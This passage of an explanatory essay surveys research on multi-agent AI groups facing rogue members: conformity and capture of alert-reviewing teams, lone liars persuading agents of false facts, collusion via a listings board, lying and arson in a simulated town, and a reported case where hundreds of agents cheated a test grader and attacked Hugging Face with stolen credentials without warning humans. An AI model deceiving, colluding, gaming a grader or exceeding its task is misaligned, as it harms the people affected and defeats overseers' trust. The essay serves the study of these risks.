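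A stricter test, using the alert with the late log line, separated the two effects. The researchers let each team settle, then ran two copies of it for sixty more rounds, one with six attackers and one with none. They also added a control in which agents saw random words instead of reasons, to check whether extra text alone made a difference.

| What agents saw of honest reasons | Dismissal without attackers | Dismissal with six attackers | Teams captured | Average rounds to capture |
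|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 70% | 6 of 6 | 19.7 |
| Real reasons | 62% | 65% | 6 of 6 | 16.5 |
| Random words | 37% | 51% | 1 of 6 | 55.5 |

The average time to capture counts a team that escaped as lasting sixty rounds. When teams saw real reasons instead of random words, the attackers added 3 points rather than 14, but they captured the teams much sooner. These teams were already close to the threshold, and five of the six crossed it even without attackers.

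Random words aren't a sensible defense. They made the teams more cautious, which isn't necessarily right when an alert is probably harmless. Still, an operator who measured only how much an attack changed a team's decisions would have chosen real reasons, which an operator counting captures would have rejected.

### When the attackers leave

Captured teams usually recovered once they had no attackers left. In one set of twelve runs, the researchers waited until six attackers had captured a team, then replaced the attackers with new honest agents, made them honest or removed them. The original honest agents left the captured state within nine rounds in every run. Average dismissal ended between 52% and 55%, close to its level before the attack. All four teams that had lost half their members later crossed the threshold again, but the researchers also watched those teams longest.

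A longer attack did not have a larger lasting effect on how the agents treated this alert. Dismissal ended at 53% whether the researchers replaced the attackers after five rounds or after thirty. But the agents had no way to expel an attacker themselves, so the experiment shows only that capture can wear off once someone else removes the attackers.

Other crowds keep the attackers' opinion after the attackers leave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions, such as gun control versus gun rights or cats versus dogs. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support. Agents had no memory of earlier steps.

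Let m measure the balance of opinion, from +1 when everyone supports A to −1 when everyone supports B. The researchers tested nine models on a hundred pairs of opinions, and almost always found that the probability of choosing A fitted one formula:

P(A) = ½ × (tanh[β × (m + h)] + 1)

Here β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own bias, which is positive if it favours A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1.

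Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. But if 95% of the group supports B, m is −0.9, and the agent chooses A only about 4% of the time. The group stays with B although every member leans slightly towards A. This can happen only if β exceeds 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

When β is 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent with a stronger leaning would eventually pull away from the majority, and the group would return to A.

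The same mathematics explains why the alert reviewers recovered. Near an even split in De Marzo's groups, one more percentage point of support for an opinion makes agents about β points more likely to choose it. If β is above 1, a small shift can keep growing. In the reviewers' fitted model, one more point of dismissal produced only about 0.47 of a point in the next round of influence. The effect shrank with each round, so the team drifted back to its old level once the pressure stopped. The estimated upper limit on this figure was 0.90, but its error range extended slightly above 1, so the margin of safety was uncertain.

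De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In their main example, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and permanently changed the group's view on how to classify gender. On renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some opinions, fewer than 10% of agents were enough, but the researchers don't report a test with a single stubborn agent.

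A group of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck in the view it would normally reject for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. More capable models tended to follow the majority more closely, so better models alone may not solve this problem.

These agents had only each other's votes to guide them and no other evidence, which probably encouraged them to follow the majority. Some of the questions also have no right answer. Yang (2026) warns in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* that apparent social influence may only reflect a view the model already held. This is less of a concern here because the captured groups held the opposite view to the one their model favoured.

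### How large a minority?

Researchers have measured thresholds most carefully for conventions, where agents need to agree but it doesn't matter on what. In the naming game, two agents each pick a word and score points if they match. After a population has settled on one word, committed agents keep using a different one. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the population switch.

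In experiments with people, the critical mass was 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. For language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), as reported in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026).

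The word the attackers promote also matters. For one pair of words in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), 3% of agents could switch a population of DeepSeek agents from one word to the other, but switching it back took more than 63%. Some populations abandoned a word without any attackers, and others never adopted the attackers' word, however many attackers there were. How well a safe habit holds might therefore depend on which alternative the attackers promote.

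The attackers' position in the network matters too. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, most with few contacts and a small number with many. The median critical mass was 3% when the attackers were the best-connected agents, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. A rogue agent that assigns everyone else's work could therefore do more harm than one at the edge of the group.

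None of this shows that one agent is enough to sway a crowd. In a population of 10,000, 3% is 300 agents. It would be one agent in a group of 33, but these thresholds describe large populations, and Flint and colleagues found that the critical mass in small ones can vary a lot from run to run. There is also no evidence to favor one word over another, so an agent gives up the old word as soon as it expects others to use the new one. A reviewer with a clear rule in front of it has a reason to hold out.

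### One voice against nine

A single rogue agent was enough to sway a group discussion of facts. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents spent sixteen rounds discussing a question such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. One or three attackers kept asserting a plausible wrong answer, here Muriel Spark instead of John Wyndham. After each round, the researchers privately asked every honest agent for its answer.

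Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer. That share rose to 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three. These figures are averages over six models. A lone attacker's success varied from 19% to 74% depending on the model and the set of questions.

Adding more honest agents barely reduced the attacker's success. The attacker converted 45.6% of honest agents when it faced just one, and 39.3% on the same questions when it faced nine. The difference wasn't statistically significant, even though the attacker's share of the messages fell from half to a tenth. In the larger groups, the honest agents mostly failed to correct each other.

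This is a much worse result than the single attacker's three-point effect on the alert reviewers. The reviewers had the evidence in front of them in every round, while the agents answering trivia could rely only on what they remembered from training. Nobody had warned the trivia agents about liars or asked them to check facts. The attacker also addressed all of them at once instead of meeting them in pairs. These differences probably explain much of the gap, but no experiment has tested them separately.

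Answering correctly at first gave models little protection against attackers. On one set of questions, Tencent's Hy3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% correctly before the discussion. After three attackers spoke, Hy3 switched to the false answer on 25% of the questions it had answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%.

The damage was also hard to see. With three attackers in the group, honest agents privately gave the false answer after 52% of their turns but openly endorsed it in only 20%. In the rest of that 52%, they hedged, talked about something else or occasionally rejected the claim. Agents that still privately gave the true answer openly rejected the false one in only 62% of their turns. Someone monitoring the conversation would have missed about two-thirds of the cases in which an agent had already changed its answer.

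Huang and colleagues checked whether agents were merely reporting the group's view. When asked for their own view, the agents kept 86% of their false answers.

Honest agents then seemed to spread the error themselves. An agent had a 9% chance of switching to the false answer in the next round if no other honest agent had adopted it, and a 66% chance if five or more had. Some of that increase may come from the questions, since honest agents are likely to be misled on the same ones. With three attackers, about 80% of the eventual damage had happened by the fourth round, so a warning at the end of the discussion would have been too late to prevent most of it.

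The models in this experiment were much less capable than the best ones, and nobody has yet tested whether telling the agents to correct errors early would protect them.

### The liar and the lone witness

An agent may be able to recognise bad evidence and still be swayed by it in a group. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 identified fabricated statistics every time it saw them in isolation. But in a group thread where four sources disagreed, a fabricated statistic moved the model's estimate as much as a valid one did. Some models noted the fabrication in their reasoning and still endorsed the source.

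Anthropic's test with four scouts, one of which lied, required the same ability. A simple strategy is to trust every scout and average their reports. A better one is to ignore a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to perfect detection, and Mythos 5 handled frequent lies much better than the Sonnet models did.

The better strategy needs at least two honest witnesses to the same fact. If the rogue is the only agent that can see a server, no other agent can contradict its report. If two other scouts make the same mistake, the strategy discards the scout that was right.

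Sometimes the agent that disagrees with everyone else is the only one that is right, as in Anthropic's hidden-fact test. The facts that every member knew pointed to the wrong option, and groups of every model except Mythos 5 did worse than a coin toss because they failed to use what only one member knew.

People have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spend much more time on facts that everyone knows than on facts that only one member knows. The review also found that groups are less likely to find the best answer when the facts are split among members than when everyone has all of them.

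In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), the older model GPT-4.1 chose correctly 73% of the time when it had all the facts, but less than 1% of the time when it had only its own share of them and had not yet discussed them. People chose correctly 60% and 12.5% of the time, respectively. When the GPT-4.1 agents then talked, they mostly converged on what they already had in common.

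Making agents more suspicious would help in the lying-scout test but hurt in the hidden-fact test. In both, an agent hears one other agent contradict the apparent consensus, but it should ignore the liar and listen to the agent with the hidden fact.

Suppose an agent meets a hundred lone dissenters, of whom fifty are lying and fifty know something decisive. It will be right about fifty of them whether it believes them all or believes none, and believing a random half does no better on average. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by adjusting how much the agent trusts dissenters in general.

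The agent needs a way to tell the two kinds of dissenter apart. It could ask for the evidence, check whether a third agent can confirm it, or consider what the dissenter would gain by lying. Anthropic points out that human courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents in its tests had no court to appeal to and no reputation to lose, although agents that meet repeatedly can build reputations through gossip. Formal voting protocols can tolerate a limited number of liars without identifying them.

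The first reviewer to report a bad colleague faces the same difficulty. The other ten see one agent accusing another, and the bad colleague can accuse the reviewer in return. They have to decide whom to trust unless the reviewer shows them evidence they can check against the rule themselves, such as an alert that the colleague closed even though a required record was missing.

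## What happens in simulations when agents can shun or punish a defector?

Honest agents that have identified the bad one still need a way to stop it. Researchers study this with games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others, but all of them lose if everyone does so. A defector is a player that benefits from the others' cooperation without cooperating. It may not be a rogue, since its owner may want it to defect, but the others still have to stop it. To do so, they impose a sanction, which is a penalty for breaking a rule and can range from shunning to removal.

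### Giving, fishing and chipping in

In a repeated giving game, one agent at a time can give up 1 point so that another gains 5. The same two agents never meet twice, so the recipient can't return the favour, but another agent might. A defector accepts gifts and never gives any. The others can shun it by giving it nothing, which saves them 1 point each time, so nobody has a reason to leave the shunning to someone else.

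In a shared-resource game, agents draw on something that grows back unless they take too much. Suppose four agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes, and the fish left at the end of each month double by the next. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 60 remain and the lake refills. If one agent takes 30 tonnes each month instead, only 40 remain after the first month, and they double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month.

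The other three agents can't reduce the defector's catch by shunning it, because it takes its fish straight from the lake. They could keep the fish from running out by cutting their combined catch to 20 tonnes, but then each would get less than 7 tonnes while the defector got 30. If the defector took 60 tonnes a month, the fish would run out even if the others stopped fishing.

In a public-goods game, agents pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. Suppose five agents have 10 each and the pot doubles. If all five pay in everything, each ends up with 20. If one keeps its 10, everyone gets 16 from the pot, so the free-rider has 26. The others could stop paying in, but that would hurt all of them.

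Some versions let agents pay to punish. If an agent can spend 1 to take 3 from the free-rider, and all four of the others do, the free-rider drops to 14, less than it would have had by cooperating. But three punishers would already bring it down to 17, so each of the four has a reason to save its money, as in the theory of punishment above.

### Gossip about strangers

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the giving game with groups of nine agents and eight models. They told the agents to care only about their own long-run payoff. Over 36 rounds, each agent met every other agent once and was the giver in four of its eight meetings. Only the two agents who met saw whether the giver gave.

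In one version of the game, nobody could talk about what happened. In another, the recipient posted a public message about the giver, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. In a third, the giver could also post its own account. The table shows how often agents gave when they expected the game to go on indefinitely. The first four models listed are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the last four are chat models, which answer directly.

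| Model | No gossip | Recipient reports | Giver reports too |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (non-thinking) | 0% | 94% | 73% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% |

Gossip works by giving selfish agents a reason to be generous. Let c be the cost of a gift, b its value to the recipient, and γ the weight an agent puts on a payoff one turn later compared with the same payoff now. An agent that gives on its first turn, receives on its second and so on can expect

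−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

An agent gets 0 if it refuses to give once and everyone then shuns it for good, so giving is worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. The agents in the table had a γ of 0.99. When the researchers lowered γ to 0.5, DeepSeek's thinking model gave 80% of the time, and at 0.1, below the threshold, it never gave. GPT-4o Mini gave every time even at 0.1, so its giving had little to do with its reputation.

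Reputation also stops motivating selfish agents to give if they know when the game will end. A gift in the last round can't earn a later reward, so a selfish agent won't give then. That removes the reward for giving in the round before, and so on back to the start. When the agents knew the game would stop after 36 rounds, none of the reasoning models gave more than 2% of the time, even with gossip. A rogue that expects to seize power soon is in a similar position, because it won't need anyone's good opinion afterward.

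The researchers then added an agent that always defected and never posted anything. The others gave it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. Even gradual shunning can leave a defector worse off than an agent that always gives. An agent that gives four times and receives four gifts ends up with 16. A defector that receives first and then refuses has collected at most three gifts, worth 15, by its third refusal, so if everyone shuns it from then on, it ends up with less.

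A harder test used two colluders that always defected, praised each other and accused the rest of defecting. With most of the eight models, the honest agents were still better off on average than the colluders. The more capable agents compared the public messages with their own experience, discounted the false accusations and stopped giving to the colluders. Agents sometimes sent false messages even when there was no attacker. A Gemini agent praised a partner for a gift the partner never made, and a Qwen agent publicly condemned a generous partner.

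Self-reports damaged cooperation more than these occasional errors did. When givers could post their own accounts, cooperation collapsed with Qwen, Kimi and LLaMA. One Qwen agent reasoned that nobody had a track record in the first round, so it could refuse, claim to have given and leave the others unsure whom to believe. This version is more realistic, because a rogue agent will usually be able to speak in its own defense. DeepSeek's thinking model and o4-mini coped well with self-reports, which suggests that better models may be harder to fool this way.

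The form of the gossip mattered too. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents which number was good, and even then several models did worse than with words. A sentence can also explain whether an agent refused to reward a defector or refused out of greed, which a bare score can't show.

Three features of the game make gossip look more powerful than it would be against a rogue. First, the worst a defector can do is withhold a gift, so the others need only withhold theirs in return. Second, witnesses have no reason to hide the truth. In Zhu and colleagues' proof that gossip can sustain giving, a recipient's payoff is the same whatever it says, but a witness that expected a rogue to retaliate would have a reason to keep quiet. Third, the agents kept the same names throughout, whereas on the open internet a shunned agent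 might return under a new one.

Shunning works similarly in trade. The same study also simulated a market of six sellers and six buyers, in which low-quality goods were cheaper to make and buyers could refuse to buy. With DeepSeek's thinking model, sellers offered high-quality goods 11% of the time without public reviews and 99% of the time with them. With GPT-4o Mini, reviews barely changed how well the traders did overall.

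### One overfisher among four

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put one defector into groups of four that shared a resource. They used GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents negotiate in ordinary language and then each decide how much to take. The main setting was a fishery, and runs lasted up to 12 rounds.

The defector followed a detailed plan. Before the game, a language model wrote several plans for a given kind of bad behavior. The researchers' system threw out those that broke the rules and scored the rest on how faithful, profitable, persuasive and hard to detect they were. It then revised the winning plan after every round in light of what the others had said. The researchers tried six kinds of behavior:

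| Behavior | What the defector does | How soon the fishery collapses |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Takes a large share early, so that the others have to accept what is left | Soonest |
| Greed | Takes more than its share while sounding polite | Soonest |
| Threats | Threatens the others to make them give up fish | In between |
| Panic buying | Overfishes because it fears that the others will | In between |
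| Deception | Promises restraint and plans to break its word | Later |
| Punishment | Harms agents that break rules or compete with it, even at its own expense | Latest |

Groups of four cooperative agents running GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5-mini always kept the fishery going for all 12 rounds. With one defector, the fishery lasted an average of 5.2 rounds with GPT-4.1-mini and 6.0 with GPT-5-mini across all six behaviors. GPT-5-mini groups still reached the end in a fifth of runs, while GPT-4.1-mini groups never did.

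Some other models did badly even without a defector. Groups running Llama 3.3 70B lasted 8 rounds without one and 2 rounds with one. Groups running Mistral-7B destroyed the resource in the first round with or without a defector.

Much of the damage came from the defector's planning. When the defector used a single unscored, unrevised plan, the group's overall health score fell to about 51% of its normal level. When it used the best-scoring of several plans, the health score fell to 27%.

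Like the fishers in the lake example, the three honest agents could argue with the defector or change their own catch, but GovSim gave them no way to exclude the defector. The results show how fragile a group is without an effective sanction, but they aren't evidence that agents would fail to use one.

The last row of the table lists punishment as a vice, although a group needs it when somebody breaks the rules. The punisher did the least harm because the other three agents gave it little reason to act. It would presumably act more often in a group with a real overfisher. If it could punish only by overfishing in return, it would help to empty the lake.

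### Do better reasoners free-ride more?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in public-goods games. If this holds generally, smarter agents might contribute less to a common defense against a rogue, even if they would be good at fighting it.

Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives rather than less cooperative in itself. Their reasoning models never gave without gossip, but some gave almost every time once gossip made it worthwhile. But Kimi-K2 still gave about half the time when γ was 0.1 and giving couldn't benefit it. Some chat models gave even when it left them worse off.

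The two findings are compatible. A public-goods game without sanctions rewards free-riding, and a model that reasons well will notice this. A credible threat of fines should get such models to contribute, since the free-rider's payoff in the earlier example falls from 26 to 14 if all four others punish it.

Self-interested agents may not pay to fine a defector, since each would rather leave that to the others. They should be much more willing to shun one, because shunning saves them money. Agents that value everyone's payoff don't have this free-rider problem with fines, but all the agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had instructions to look after themselves.

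### Talking the group round

Cooperative agents might persuade the rest of their group to behave better instead of punishing a defector. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few of them could do this in a game between two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, the members of each team argued in turn and then voted on whether to cooperate with the other team. Each team gained 3 if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. Three rounds had higher stakes to make betrayal more tempting.

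The researchers trained a persuasive cooperator, which they call a seed. They had the model Kimi-K2 argue for cooperation in 10,000 games, kept the examples in which it cooperated and appealed to everyone's welfare, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on them. Teams of five ordinary Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. This rose to 62.2% when one of the five was a seed, and to 95.6% when all five were.

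Most of the effect came from the seeds' arguments. When a single seed could only announce its vote, cooperation reached just 38%. Teams with three seeds eventually cooperated every time, and they still cooperated in 82.5% of rounds after the researchers replaced the seeds with ordinary agents. But the ordinary agents could see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have kept doing what had worked.

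Another seed, trained by the same method to argue for defection, cut cooperation among ordinary LLaMA-3.1-8B agents from 62% to 13%. A cooperative seed based on LLaMA had raised it from about 63% to 97%. One skilled persuader could therefore change cooperation in these teams a great deal in either direction, and the harmful one had the larger effect. The next test should put one of each in the same team.

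A larger team didn't dilute a seed's influence. In two of the game's scenarios, adding one seed to a team of 15 raised cooperation from 52% and 60% to between 98% and 100%. In teams of five with one seed, cooperation reached only 36% in one scenario and 80% in the other. Agents that the seed convinces may go on to convince others. A harmful seed might benefit from a larger team in the same way, as the lone liar in the trivia discussions did when it kept most of its influence against nine honest agents.

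Seeds were less effective when they could talk to only one agent at a time. In a second simulation, 100 agents moved around a grid and had to trade sugar and spice with each other to avoid starving. The success rate for trades between ordinary agents was 34.8% with no seeds and 38.2% when half the population were seeds. The difference was larger late in the simulation, at 17.9% with no seeds and 55.3% with half the population as seeds. But when seeds made up only a fifth of the population, the late rate was 9.7%, worse than with no seeds. Agents whose early trades failed tended to become more selfish, and small numbers of seeds didn't reach enough of them in time.

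In a public-goods game with no vote, ordinary agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 to 73.4 as the number of seeds rose from zero to four, and no fines were needed.

These results suggest that a few good agents can stop a group from drifting into bad habits, but they are less encouraging about a rogue that won't change its mind. In the team game, once the other members agree to cooperate, they outvote a stubborn defector and the whole team cooperates. In a public-goods game, the defector can keep free-riding, and it gains more when its neighbours are more generous.

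### Ten agents in a town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents many more ways to respond than the one or two in the games above. Ten agents lived for up to 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a town hall and a police station. Each agent had a role, such as conflict mediator or risk researcher, and over 120 tools, including some for theft, violence and arson, which the rules banned.

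With a 70% vote at the town hall, the residents could pass laws, penalise an agent or remove it permanently. They also controlled much of each other's income, because every few days they voted on who deserved a grant of credits. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out, so in principle the residents could have let an offender die by denying it grants. But a thief could take up to ten credits at a time from anyone nearby, which made it less dependent on its neighbours' votes.

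Emergence AI ran four towns, each with ten agents that all used the same model, and a fifth town that mixed the four models. The crime counts in the table come from the company's online account, *Emergence World*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
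| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town instead of 352. Their figures come from one representative run of each town, and results varied between runs, so the large differences between towns are more reliable than any exact count. The models were also cheap versions rather than their makers' best.

Self-government failed to restrain offenders in the Gemini town. The residents voted regularly, with a healthy amount of disagreement, and added 12 articles to their constitution. But nobody enforced the laws they passed, and crime kept rising until the last day.

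In the Grok town, the agents did punish each other, but one at a time and in anger. On the first day, an agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, who hit back at once. About an hour later, a third agent stole Anchor's credits, and Anchor threatened the thief with a town-wide bounty. By the end of the day, five of the ten agents had broken the law. Retaliation became part of the disorder, and all ten were dead within four days.

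The Claude town had no crimes to punish, so it shows that agents can keep the peace among themselves but doesn't show whether they can restrain an offender. Its residents approved 98% of the proposals they voted on, which might make it easy for a rogue to pass a harmful law. The researchers also checked agents' statements against payment records and found 18 cases of agents lying about needing credits in the Claude town, the most of any town. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down, when it still had some.

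The mixed town comes closest to a crowd with a few rogues in it. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Over the first week and a half, Flora twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, as well as the library. On day 10 Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Kade had committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. The retaliation didn't stop Flora, which burned twelve buildings on day 12, compared with three on day 4.

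According to ThePrint, which cites *The Guardian*, the residents were so worried by the agents' behavior that they drafted an "agent removal act" and removed Mira with at least 70% of the vote. Emergence AI reports that Mira cast the deciding vote, so the motion would have failed if Mira had wanted to stay and voted no. The case shows that a crowd of agents can write a rule for expelling a member and come close to using it without that member's consent.

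Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, which Emergence AI says happened when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the community may have brought its offenders under control, but there may simply have been fewer agents left to commit crimes.

The Grok agents provide better evidence of restraint. In their own town, 4.6% of their actions were violations, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the influence of more law-abiding neighbours. Another possible reason is that each Grok agent in the mixed town had only two other Grok agents around instead of nine, which may have made a punch less likely to start a feud. One run with three Grok agents is too little data to separate these explanations.

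### Exclusion and force

The simulations differ most in whether the defector needs the other agents. In the giving game, all its gains come from gifts, so the others can end them by not giving. In the fishery, it can take fish from the lake without the others' help. In the town, it needs credits, which its neighbours award but which it can also steal.

Agents can stop a rogue by exclusion, which means refusing to deal with it, if its plan takes more resources than it can get without anyone's willing help, by its own work or by theft. If it can get enough that way, exclusion fails even when every other agent joins in, and they need force, which means stopping the rogue whether or not it depends on anyone.

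Exclusion can also deter a defector that could manage alone, if it would lose more by being shunned than it would gain by defecting. But this works only on an agent that wants to keep dealing with the others. An arsonist needed little from Flora's neighbours, since starting a fire required nobody's cooperation.

The twelfth reviewer in the company's security team is a similar case. Its colleagues could refuse to talk to it, but it would keep closing every alert the company sent because it doesn't need anything from them. Someone with the authority to redirect the alerts or suspend its account would have to stop it.

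The effect of exclusion therefore depends on who excludes the rogue, not on how many do. A rogue that rents its computers can keep running if a thousand agents refuse to speak to it, but not if its cloud provider closes its account. If it can switch to another provider, exclusion works only when every provider refuses it, so one careless provider can undo it.

To stop a rogue that runs on stolen or hidden machines, the crowd needs force, along with the strength, information and permission to use it. In the simulated town, a separate administrator built into the platform carried out any vote that passed, and an agent the residents had voted to remove could not resist. Agents on the open internet have no such administrator, so even after a unanimous vote they would have to stop the rogue themselves.

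## Do the other agents resist, stay silent or join in?

A crowd may have every power it needs and still fail because its members all make the same mistake. The earlier figure of a 99.4% chance that at least one of a hundred lookouts spots the rogue assumed that each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, but the chances for copies of one model aren't independent.

Suppose that in half of all cases the hundred lookouts all see or all miss the same thing, and that in the other half they are independent. The probability that anyone spots the rogue is then

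½ × 5% + ½ × 99.4% ≈ 52%

Adding more lookouts barely helps. A thousand have a 52.5% chance of detection, and more can't raise it, because half the time the whole crowd sees no more than one lookout would. Doubling each lookout's chance to 10% raises the group's chance only to 55%. Leaving each lookout's chance unchanged but reducing the share of cases in which they all behave alike from half to a tenth would raise the group's chance to 90%.

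An operator who tested the lookouts one at a time would not see the difference between the two crowds, because each lookout in either crowd spots 5% of rogues. On average, five lookouts out of a hundred spot a rogue in both crowds, but the copies tend to notice or miss the same rogues, so sometimes all hundred notice and often none does.

Correlation between the agents helps if many of them have to see the problem for themselves before the crowd acts. If twenty of the hundred must spot the rogue, independent agents succeed less than once in a million times, while the partly correlated crowd succeeds 2.5% of the time. Usually, though, one agent with evidence it can show the others should be enough.

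### Copies make the same choices

In Anthropic's experiments of August 2026, copies often made the same choices. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name, agents in several runs of a writers' workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a swarm to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

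The agents behaved just as alike when their choices affected each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Anthropic's agents played it repeatedly and could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In theory, copies that expect each other to choose alike could avoid this by cooperating.

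In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Agents also collude without talking. When Anthropic removed every direct channel from the pricing game described earlier, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Sellers normally check an overcharging rival by undercutting it, but matching prices removed that check. The agents had instructions to maximise profit, so this is weak evidence about agents that share a goal. But it shows that an operator can't prevent collusion just by blocking private messages.

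Training agents to stand up to bad peers can backfire. Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents and to do well in business. Anderson reports that Claude then began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a competitive business simulation. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

### Seven hundred agents join an attack

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a crowd of agents facing misbehavior among its members. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through one particular flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of these found they could leave each other messages on a server inside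 OpenAI.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were mostly or entirely copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

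The agents were trying to fool the program that graded them. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but after reading a paper about the test, they believed that the grader would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so they could have got perfect scores by handing in the answers. The group acted on this mistake for days.

Some agents hoped that private files at Hugging Face would reveal how the grader worked. On July 11, after one agent showed that it could access files on the company's server, hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, though some may have helped only briefly.

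The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
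| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, but the labels suggest that the agent that wrote "peers doing it" was not typical. Nearly all the agents thought the attack might help them pass the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

Wijk and colleagues saw no free-riding, although the theory of collective action predicts that self-interested agents will leave shared work to others. Agents gave away their discoveries, and some risked their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. One agent promised to do this, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When it then tried to put the experiment off, another agent told it that it had no chance of passing anyway and that the results could save hundreds of others, and it apparently went ahead.

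These agents could act together even when it disadvantaged them, as a crowd would need to do to stop a rogue, but they did it to cheat. They also had organisers, one of which sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of thirty randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes much of this deference to training in which agents work as helpers under another agent's direction.

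### Did anyone object?

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials to explore them. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. The agents didn't pursue the idea.

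The agents could therefore object, and they did so with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. After some confusion over identities, a few also began to sign their messages cryptographically. But the agents mostly used these tools to protect shared work from other careless agents. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before it went ahead.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer that draws on data about 1,206 agents, counts at least twenty that asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or other cheating. Three considered warning humans, but the outside investigators found no evidence that any agent did, which agrees with what Anderson wrote in August.

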